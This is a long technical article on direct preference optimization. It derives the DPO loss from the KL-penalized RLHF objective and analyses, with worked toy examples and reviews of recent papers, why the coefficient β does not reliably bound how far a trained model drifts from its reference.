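# Does β Limit How Far Direct Preference Optimization Moves a Model? Nominal and Realized KL Divergence

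## The KL penalty in RLHF and the loss DPO derives from it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then train the language model by trial and error to write responses that score well on it. Without a constraint, this training can ruin a good model, so RLHF adds a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

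DPO drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps β, which enters the DPO loss through a short derivation from the RLHF objective. Many practitioners therefore think β controls how far a model drifts in DPO. Lambert, for example, describes the KL distance in DPO as "set explicitly" by β in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Whether this is right depends on what the derivation assumes.

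### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model from which drift is measured. Usually it is the supervised fine-tuned model, a pretrained model trained further on examples of good responses, and preference training starts from a copy of it.

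Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt, the response y_w that a person preferred, and the response y_l that the person rejected. In the standard recipe, developers sample both responses from π_ref and then collect the labels, but they often depart from this in practice. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model. They had no matching reference policy, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses.

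To get from choices to numbers, both RLHF and DPO normally assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data can't determine the absolute level of reward. The model also rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

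### KL divergence over whole responses

For a single response, the log-ratio is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive when the trained policy makes the response more likely than the reference does. The reverse KL is the average log-ratio over responses that the trained policy itself produces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_(y∼π)[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), swaps the roles and averages over responses from the reference. Both are zero only when the two policies are identical. Reverse KL grows when the trained policy often writes things the reference would rarely write, and it is infinite if the policy writes something the reference gives probability zero. Forward KL grows when the trained policy rarely writes things the reference often writes. Estimating the reverse KL takes fresh samples from the model in training, while samples from the reference are enough for the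 forward KL, a difference central to the analysis in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). The RLHF penalty uses the reverse KL, and from here on "KL" alone means the reverse KL.

The KL divergences here are between distributions over complete responses. A model generates a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sequence-level KL is therefore the sum of the expected per-token KLs, so it grows with response length. For example, 0.1 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a hundred tokens, where a nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms.

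The size of a nat is easier to see with a policy that samples from π_ref and keeps only the responses in some favored set. If π_ref produces a response in that set once in a thousand samples, every kept response has a log-ratio of log 1000, and the KL is 6.9 nats. A KL of ten nats corresponds to keeping about one response in 22,000.

### The RLHF objective and its exact solution

For each prompt, RLHF seeks the policy that maximizes

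J(π) = E_(y∼π)[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

and then averages over prompts. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Since the KL is itself an average over π, both terms fit under one expectation:

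J(π) = E_(y∼π)[r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now write r as β·log exp(r/β) and fold it into the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·E_(y∼π)[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it need not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), fixes that. The sum Z(x) goes by the name of partition function, and the normalized distribution is

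π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

With this definition the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term with Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the only maximum is at π = π*. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this form to show that the optimum is unique.

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(r/β). If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between them by e, about 2.7, when β = 1, and by e^10, about 22,000, when β = 0.1. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor doesn't change the optimal policy, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward.

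### How PPO-based RLHF approximates the solution

Z(x) sums over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model, and developers approach π* by training instead. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues established this approach in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labelers picked the best of four continuations, the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, and PPO trained the policy on its own output. At each step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts β times each response's log-ratio from its score. Because the responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model in training, the subtracted term has an expected value of exactly β·KL(π‖π_ref). Lambert's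 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists four models in this setup: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference and a learned value function, which estimates how good each state is.

The result is an approximation, and Ziegler and colleagues tested how good it was using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the reward of π* by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, PPO was still well short of that optimum at equal KL, though longer training largely closed the gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, KL penalty coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results in human ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

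### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO turns the formula for π* around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The log-ratio is easy to compute for any given response. Z(x) is the obstacle, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Each reward contains the same β·log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

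r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β·[log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The bracket is the pair margin ρ, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the human choice is then σ(βρ), which no longer contains the reward or the partition function.

Everything so far is an identity about π*. The approximation comes in the next step, which replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, and picks the parameters θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Minimizing the negative log-likelihood over the dataset D is the DPO loss:

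L_DPO(θ) = −E_((x,y_w,y_l)∼D)[log σ(β·ρ_θ)].

Before the first update π_θ equals π_ref, every margin is zero, and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69.

DPO replaces the reward with the implicit reward, r̂_θ(x,y) = β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality, because any reward function, once shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt, equals the implicit reward of some policy. Fitting π_θ with the DPO loss is therefore the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model. No separate reinforcement learning step is needed, because when r̂_θ is substituted into the formula for the optimal policy, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the result is π_θ itself.

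That last fact means that a DPO model always solves the RLHF objective exactly for its own implicit reward, which changes with every update. This exactness has probably done much to make β look like a hard limit, but it holds for the untrained model, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere, and would hold equally for a model that training had badly degraded. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* also cautions that the identity does not mean that training maximizes any fixed reward.

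### The bound on drift

With a fixed reward, β does limit how far an exact solution can move. The optimum scores at least as well as every other policy, including the reference, and the reference pays no penalty because its KL from itself is zero. Hence

E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[r],

and rearranging gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r]) / β.

The gain in average reward cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, so if every reward lies between −R and R, the KL is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues prove the same bound in a slightly different way for a learned reward model with capped output.

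By the expression for r in terms of π*, the reward gain is exactly β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL, so the bound in the first inequality overshoots by the forward KL. The bound also holds for any policy whose penalized reward J is at least that of the reference, even if the policy is far from π*. PPO starts at the reference and tries to raise J on samples from the current policy, so any PPO run that has raised J at all, on the learned reward, satisfies the bound.

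Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is ordinary, with reference probability 0.6 and reward 0. Response B is poor, with reference probability 0.3 and reward −1. Response C is excellent but rare, with reference probability 0.1 and reward +1. These rewards give R = 1.

At β = 0.5 the unnormalized weights are 0.6 for A, 0.3·e^(−2) = 0.041 for B and 0.1·e^2 = 0.739 for C. They sum to Z = 1.380, and dividing by Z gives the optimal policy. Its average reward is 0.51, against −0.2 for the reference. Dividing the gain of 0.71 by β gives a limit of 1.41 nats, and the actual KL is 0.69. The same calculation for two other values of β:

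| β | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Reward gain / β | 2R/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.112 | 0.277 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.029 | 0.536 | 0.69 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 2.30 | 12.0 | 20 |

The KL is below the limit of 2R/β in every row. At small β the limit hardly matters in this example, because no policy over these three responses can have a KL above log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the KL of a policy that always writes C. Language models have no such low ceiling. The reference may give a particular hundred-token response a probability of e^(−100) or less, and a policy that always wrote that response would have a KL of at least 100 nats.

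DPO can reproduce this table. Suppose people label all three pairs an unlimited number of times and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, preferring C over A 73% of the time, A over B 73%, and C over B 88%. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the margins are 2, 2 and 4 nats. Because probabilities must sum to one, those margins determine the middle row. DPO then has the same KL as RLHF and is subject to the same limit.

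In the row for β = 1, the optimal policy still writes A more than twice as often as C, although people prefer C, because the reference favored A by six to one and the reward difference multiplies the odds of C against A by only 2.7. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum always ranks the preferred response higher. That seems too strong. With unlimited labels, DPO at β = 1 reaches its lowest loss at a margin of 1 nat between C and A, which is the RLHF optimum, even though that policy still ranks A above C. Their condition does identify when a weak update will leave a bad ranking in place, but it has no bearing on how large the KL is.

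### What DPO needs in order to inherit the bound

The three-response case works because the data determine the implicit reward of every response. Song and colleagues note that, in general, the equivalence of DPO and RLHF assumes that β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) matches the true reward for all prompts and all responses, at least up to a constant shift for each prompt. They call such a guarantee unrealistic. Supervised learning gives accuracy only on average, over examples like those in the training data.

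*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expresses the DPO solution as the minimizer of a weighted sum over response pairs. Each term is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one the implicit reward predicts, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. This KL compares two yes-or-no probabilities for one pair, so it is different from the KL between policies. A pair that never occurs has weight zero, so responses missing from the dataset can end up with whatever implicit reward the network gives them. The KL from the reference, however, averages over the responses the trained model writes.

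The bound 2R/β does not limit the KL in DPO when R is the largest implicit reward in absolute value. R is then β times the largest absolute log-ratio, so β cancels and the bound becomes twice the largest absolute log-ratio. That bound holds for any two distributions. In PPO, developers can control R by clipping or normalizing the reward model's output, as is standard practice.

Nominal regularization is how close to the reference model β would keep the trained model if training solved the RLHF objective exactly for the true reward. Realized KL is the divergence measured on the trained model. The two can differ even in RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. They could do this because PPO generates the samples needed to estimate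 the KL during training. Ordinary DPO training generates no samples and never computes this KL.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained the same model at several values of β with everything else fixed, and the final KL was highest at an intermediate value. This is direct evidence against the simple reading of β, in which the KL falls steadily as β rises, as the exact solution implies. How much of a DPO model's realized KL does β determine, and what determines the rest?

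## What the DPO loss constrains and why the KL can still grow without limit

The KL from the reference averages over all of the trained model's output, but the DPO loss depends only on the pair margin ρ of each dataset pair. Two models with the same margin on every dataset pair have the same loss, however much the rest of their output differs.

Suppose an update lowers the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses by 5 nats each. The margin doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either, and the update is said to follow a null direction of the loss. But the model now generates each response about 150 times less often. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain what these two lose. If the dataset holds no other response to that prompt, the gain goes to responses that no labeler compared.

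Raising β doesn't limit the common shift. β multiplies the margin, and the shift doesn't change the margin, so the shift doesn't affect the loss at any β.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of about 1/2 each and C a probability of 10^(−40). A probability that small is not extreme for text, since a hundred-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.4 has about the same probability overall.

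Labelers compare only A and B, and A wins 75% of the time. With β = 1 the expected loss is

L = −0.75·log σ(ρ) − 0.25·log σ(−ρ),

which is lowest when σ(ρ) = 0.75, or ρ = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The reference gives A and B equal probability, so ρ is simply log(π(A)/π(B)), and the loss reaches its minimum whenever the model writes A three times as often as B. The probability of C, call it c, doesn't appear in the loss. Every policy of the form

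(0.75(1−c), 0.25(1−c), c), with c below 1,

is an exact minimizer. The KL of these policies is

KL = 0.131·(1−c) + 92.1·c − H(c),

where 92.1 is −log 10^(−40) and H(c) = −c·log c − (1−c)·log(1−c) is never more than 0.69.

| c | A | B | Loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^(−40) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.562 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.562 | 9.0 |
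| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.562 | 45.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.562 | 82.6 |

RLHF would pick the top row. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% win rate means that A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. If C's reward lies between the two, the rewards span 1.10 and the bound on drift is 1.10 nats at β = 1. The DPO loss is no worse for the policy with c = 0.5, but its drift is about forty times that bound.

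Raising β to 10 lowers the RLHF limit to 0.11 nats. It also lowers the best margin for DPO to 0.11, so the minimizers produce A only 1.12 times as often as B. But the loss still does not constrain c, and the minimizer with c = 0.5 still has a KL of 45.4 nats. In this example, the rarity of C limits the KL to 92 nats, and making C rarer raises that limit whatever β is.

This is hard to see from the dataset responses. At c = 0.5, the log-ratios of A and B are −0.29 and −1.39, and the forward KL is only 0.84 nats. Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from C, which the reference would never produce and which is not in the data.

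### Rank deficiency

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites DPO as a regression to show that the same thing happens in any realistic dataset. A vector represents the model, with one entry for the log-ratio of each possible prompt-response pair. Each preference becomes a row with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying that row by the vector gives the pair margin. Stacking the rows gives a matrix Q, and the DPO loss is a logistic regression with Q as its data.

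Q has one row per preference and one column for each possible response to each prompt. The summarization dataset in the same paper has 92,000 preferences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The rank of Q can't exceed its number of rows, so its null space, the set of vectors that Q multiplies to zero, has almost as many dimensions as Q has columns.

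Their proposition requires that some vector in the null space of Q involve only responses from the dataset, and that every prompt have at least one response outside the dataset. Under these conditions, infinitely many minima of the loss place weight on responses outside the data. The proof starts from one minimizer and adds a null vector that lowers the log-probability of a dataset response. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities no longer sum to one. Raising the probability of an unseen response restores the sum to one without changing the loss, because that response's column in Q is all zeros.

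The condition on the null space seems to hold for every preference dataset. Each row of Q contains one +1 and one −1, so a vector with a 1 at every compared response and 0 elsewhere is always in the null space. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one to meet and offer conflicting preferences as a way to meet it. Conflict matters instead because, when labelers disagree, the best margin is finite and the loss has a minimum.

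In their illustration, one labeler prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody compares y₃. They list the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as solutions. The second is only a limit, because the margin between y₁ and y₂ is undefined for a policy that never writes either. But if the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) is an exact minimizer, and it puts 99% of the probability on the response nobody compared.

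For a prompt with a single labeled pair, then, the loss constrains only how much the odds between the two responses have changed relative to the reference model. More comparisons on the same prompt add constraints, but only among responses that a chain of comparisons connects. Most preference datasets have one or a few pairs per prompt.

The null direction also explains why DPO training can lower the probability of the preferred responses along with the rejected ones, which has puzzled users. The average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference is exactly minus the forward KL, so it is negative for any model that has moved. Rafailov and colleagues apply this to the common practice of first fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses. Those responses then look roughly like reference samples, so their average log-ratio has to fall.

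Song and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that both preferred and rejected responses come from the reference. The identity then applies to the two together, so the likelihood of the preferred responses can still rise. A fall in likelihood is not by itself a sign of a problem. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates improved at first as the likelihood of preferred responses fell, and worsened only past some point. Whether the fall does harm depends on where the probability ends up, which the loss doesn't control.

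### Where the probability goes

A null direction shows that a model can change without changing the loss, but not whether training changes it that way. To see what happens in training, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track every possible output. A small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each among three actions, which gives 27 paths through a tree, much like three-token responses over a three-token vocabulary.

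The researchers fine-tuned the network on three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They ran DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In general, a significant share of the probability moved to paths outside the preference data, often concentrating on a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, the probability of the compared paths could shrink substantially. DPO was erratic. It sometimes kept a lot of probability on the preferred path, and three repeat runs at β = 0.1 were also noisy. The researchers think this is a sign that the loss has many solutions. The trends were similar at all three values of β.

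This test is deliberately harsh, with one preference for 27 paths, and it measures probabilities rather than KL. After fine-tuning on three paths, the network presumably gives each about a third of its probability. If DPO then moved all the probability to the one example path that is not in the preference pair, the KL would be only log 3, or about 1.1 nats. The KL gets large only when the probability moves to outputs the reference rarely generates.

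The loss has no slope along a null direction, so the model moves along it only if something else pushes it. If a model had a separate adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability) for each whole response, gradient descent in the example with A, B and C would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount, and leave C's unchanged. Training would end with c slightly below 10^(−40) and a KL of 0.13 nats, just like RLHF. Real language models produce A, B and C with the same weights, so any update that favors A over B also changes C, by an amount that depends on the network, not on the data.

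Sometimes this sharing is useful. Song and colleagues describe a policy that scores three responses by a weighted sum of two features. The first response has only the first feature, the third has only the second, and the middle response has half of each. The reference is uniform, and the data compare only the first two responses. If the true reward weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and DPO can learn from the one comparison it has that the second feature is good. It then raises the probability of the unseen third response, correctly, and lowers the other two. (The paper gives the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the unseen response the worst of the three, so the effect it describes needs them swapped.)

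In a simulation without shared features, 500 responses received random rewards between −10 and 10, and DPO was trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 250. The average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose, although the training data contained no evidence that they were good.

That result is a little puzzling, because plain gradient descent with one logit per response and a uniform reference should lower the probability of unseen responses. It keeps the sum of the compared logits fixed while spreading them apart, which raises the total weight of the compared responses. The rise in the unseen responses' probability presumably came from the optimizer or from how the researchers parameterized the policy. If so, it supports the main point, since choices unrelated to β or the preferences decided which way the probability moved.

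### Can the KL be infinite?

Song and colleagues formalize this freedom. They assume that DPO has learned well on the data distribution, meaning that over responses drawn from the reference, the implicit reward, adjusted by a constant for each prompt, has a mean squared error of at most ε against the true reward. This assumption is favorable to DPO because preference data can't determine the constant. Even so, they prove that when the reference doesn't cover some response, some policy meets the assumption and has infinite reverse KL.

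The proof uses three responses, and the reference model gives nonzero probability to only two of them. It starts from the RLHF optimum, which also gives the third response zero probability, and lowers the implicit reward of the other two by √ε. The mean squared error is then exactly ε, so the assumption still holds. Lowering the implicit reward by √ε multiplies each of the two probabilities by e^(−√ε/β), and the freed probability, 1 − e^(−√ε/β), has to go to the third response. Because the reference gives that response zero probability, the KL is infinite.

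This error is again a common shift, so it cancels in the margin and has no effect on the DPO loss. The leak grows as β decreases. With √ε = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

The infinite KL depends on the reference giving some response a probability of exactly zero. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, so every token, and therefore every finite response, has a positive probability. The reverse KL then can't exceed −log of the smallest reference probability. In the construction above, with √ε = 0.1 and β = 1, giving the third response a reference probability of 10^(−40) instead of zero makes the KL roughly 8.5 nats higher than the RLHF optimum's, rather than infinite. In practice, the KL can still be very large, and for long responses this upper bound is far too high to serve as a safeguard.

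Another proposition in the same paper doesn't require a zero probability. The reference gives one response a small probability, 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward is too high by n for that response and exactly right for every other. The mean squared error is then n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But the response's weight in the policy is proportional to e^(n/β)/n⁴, which grows without limit. Song and colleagues use this to show that the forward KL can be arbitrarily large, since it is at least about n/β − 4·log n.

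The reverse KL also grows, but more slowly. When the policy almost always produces the overrated response, its KL is about log n⁴ = 4·log n. With n = 100 and β = 1, the reference produces the overrated response once in a hundred million samples, the mean squared error of the reward is 0.0001, and the KL is 18.4 nats. If the true rewards lie between −1 and 1, exact RLHF on those rewards would have a KL of at most 2 nats. So even a softmax model can fit the data distribution very well and still have a KL far above the nominal one.

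*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* fairly objects that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output a policy like the one in the infinite-KL result. Song and colleagues show that a bad policy exists among those that meet an accuracy condition, but not that training finds it. The example with A, B and C partly addresses the objection, because its bad policies exactly minimize the loss. But which minimizer a run approaches depends on the network and the optimizer, so the example doesn't establish that training would reach a bad one.

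### When the model can't represent the reward

The model can also have too little freedom, because a network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every possible distribution over responses. The misspecification paper (October 2025) shows that DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited, correctly distributed labels and a reference that covers every response.

Its example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. Almost all comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third, and labelers correctly prefer the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between these two, βθ, equals the true gap of 1, so θ = 1/β. The first response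 therefore gains probability, while the second, which is the best of the three, loses it.

At β = 10 the DPO probabilities are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF on the same one-parameter policy would move θ in the opposite direction, to about −0.05, and raise the average reward. The direction DPO takes depends on which pairs the developers collected more of, and it would also have raised the average reward if most comparisons had been between the first two responses.

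The drift in this example is small, though, with a KL of 0.003 nats at β = 10. For large β the KL is about 1/(3β²), so a higher β does keep the model closer to the reference, as in the simple reading of β. This happens because the example has only one parameter, θ, and every comparison in the data constrains it, which leaves no null direction. The paper's general analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy in a small neighborhood of the reference, whereas Song and colleagues set β to 0.05 when they trained real models with DPO. So the paper gives a good reason to doubt that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy, but little reason to expect a large KL.

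It also concludes that covering every response is not sufficient for DPO to match RLHF. This is compatible with the guarantee Song and colleagues prove under that kind of coverage, because they assume an accurate implicit reward, which the one-parameter policy can't represent.

### Does equivalence depend on how the optimum ranks the pair?

Yang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the derivation of DPO. They argue that substituting the RLHF optimum π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid only if π* ranks the preferred response above the rejected one.

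The substitution is only algebra, so it doesn't need that condition. The margin measures how far the odds have moved from the reference, so it can be positive while π* still ranks the rejected response higher. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the substitution holds without the condition, but say the two objectives are equivalent only if it is met.

The proof of that version has a gap. To show that the condition is sufficient, it assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the rejected response also wins some of the time. To show that the condition is necessary, it takes a pair that violates the condition, moves π* slightly toward the preferred response, and calculates that the DPO loss falls. But this calculation counts only labels that favor the preferred response, and it never uses the violation. It gives the same fall in the loss for a pair that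 satisfies the condition, which would mean that π* is never optimal for DPO and contradict the proof of sufficiency.

As an example, the table shows the probability of the preferred response under each method for a prompt with only two responses, a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The condition fails in the first row and holds in the second.

| Reference | RLHF optimum | DPO, labels split 73 to 27 | DPO, all labels for the preferred response |
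|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | approaches 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | approaches 1 |

DPO matches RLHF in both rows when the labels have the frequencies that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and in neither row when every label goes the same way. Whether they match depends on the labels, not on the ranking under π*.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often their condition fails. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, it failed on 45.5% of preference pairs. We can probably learn little about DPO from that figure. The difference in reference log-probability between the two responses in a pair had a standard deviation of 47 nats, as one would expect when whole responses differ in length and wording. The average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20, so the sign of the sum of these two terms is close to a coin flip. The reward scale also looks off, because a ratio of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means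 a reward gap of 0.02, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would then choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time.

Their experiments with a damaged reference are more useful. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then ran DPO from there on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17%, while their method, which adds a margin to the loss, reached 24% to 28%. A bad reference hurts DPO, but it would also hurt exact RLHF, since π* is a reweighting of the same reference. The comparison therefore doesn't show a problem specific to DPO.

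The last column of the table is the case that matters in practice, because most datasets contain a single label for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Every pair then has a win rate of 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so for any β above zero the minimizers are limits in which every margin is infinite. According to the paper, β can slow the approach to these limits but can't change them.

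An infinite margin need not mean a large KL. If A had beaten B every time in the earlier example, a policy that always wrote A would have an infinite margin and a KL of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The KL becomes large when the probability taken from B goes to C instead, which the result of Fisch and colleagues also allows. Their minimizers include any policy that gives rejected responses vanishing probability and preferred responses some probability, however little. Nearly all of the remaining probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

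## How far training moves the policy: loss shape, β and stopping time

The DPO loss has minimizers very far from the reference, yet many DPO models stay fairly close to it. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues also found that the final KL depended clearly on β. The position of the minimum can't explain either finding, because with one label per pair it lies at infinite margins whatever β is. Both depend on how far the model gets before training ends. Training starts at the reference, the push away from it weakens as the margins grow, and developers stop after a limited number of steps.

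### A squared penalty on dataset pairs

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO as one member of a family of losses. Each loss averages f(βρ) over the dataset pairs, where f slopes downward at zero. DPO uses f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). IPO (identity preference optimization), introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), uses the squared loss (z − 1)². SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), usually with an added supervised term.

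Close to the reference the margins are small, and a Taylor expansion approximates any smooth f:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ².

For DPO, f(0) = log 2, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so

L_DPO ≈ log 2 − (β/2)·E[ρ] + (β²/8)·E[ρ²].

The term in E[ρ] is a preference term, which falls as preferred responses become more likely relative to rejected ones. The term in E[ρ²] is a penalty that grows as margins move away from zero in either direction. Tang and colleagues call this penalty offline regularization because it pulls the model toward the reference using only responses in the dataset.

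At the first update every margin is zero, so the penalty has zero gradient and only the preference term moves the policy. As a margin ρ grows, the penalty cancels a fraction βρ/2 of the preference term's push. This approximation is good while βρ is below about 1. At βρ = 1 it predicts a net push at 50% of its starting strength, compared with 54% under the DPO loss. At βρ = 2 it predicts no net push, but the DPO loss still pushes at 24% of its starting strength.

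Completing the square in the second-order expansion of a loss f around the reference gives a constant plus a positive multiple of (κβρ − 1)², where κ = |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This square is the IPO loss at κβ. For DPO, κ is 1/2, so near the reference DPO needs twice IPO's β to regularize equally strongly.

| Loss | f(z) | κ | Push on a pair as its margin grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/2 | fades but never stops |
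| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 | fades but never stops |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | stops at z = 1, then reverses |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | stops at z = 1 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | constant until z = 1, then stops |

The factor κ applies only near the reference policy. The exponential loss has the same κ as IPO, but in Tang and colleagues' language-model runs its KL at large β was closer to DPO's, so the tail of the loss probably matters more than its curvature at zero.

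Tang and colleagues write that the penalty is lowest when the policy matches the reference on every dataset response. The penalty is equally low if the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair then shift by the same amount, because every margin stays at zero. Offline regularization therefore does not constrain the null directions of the loss.

### The gradient of the KL as a squared penalty

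The squared penalty is closely related to the KL itself. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of a response, so that the KL is the average of ℓ over samples from π. Changing the parameters changes both the sampling probabilities and the log-ratios, which gives the gradient two terms:

∇KL = E_(y∼π)[ℓ(y)·∇log π(y)] + E_(y∼π)[∇log π(y)].

The second term is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

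Now sample two responses independently from π, hold them fixed, and differentiate the square of their margin ρ = ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂):

∇ρ² = 2·(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))·(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

Multiplying out gives four products. The two that mix y₁ with y₂ average to zero, because the responses are independent and ∇log π averages to zero. Each of the others averages to ∇KL. Hence

∇KL = E[∇(ρ²/4)], with y₁ and y₂ sampled from π.

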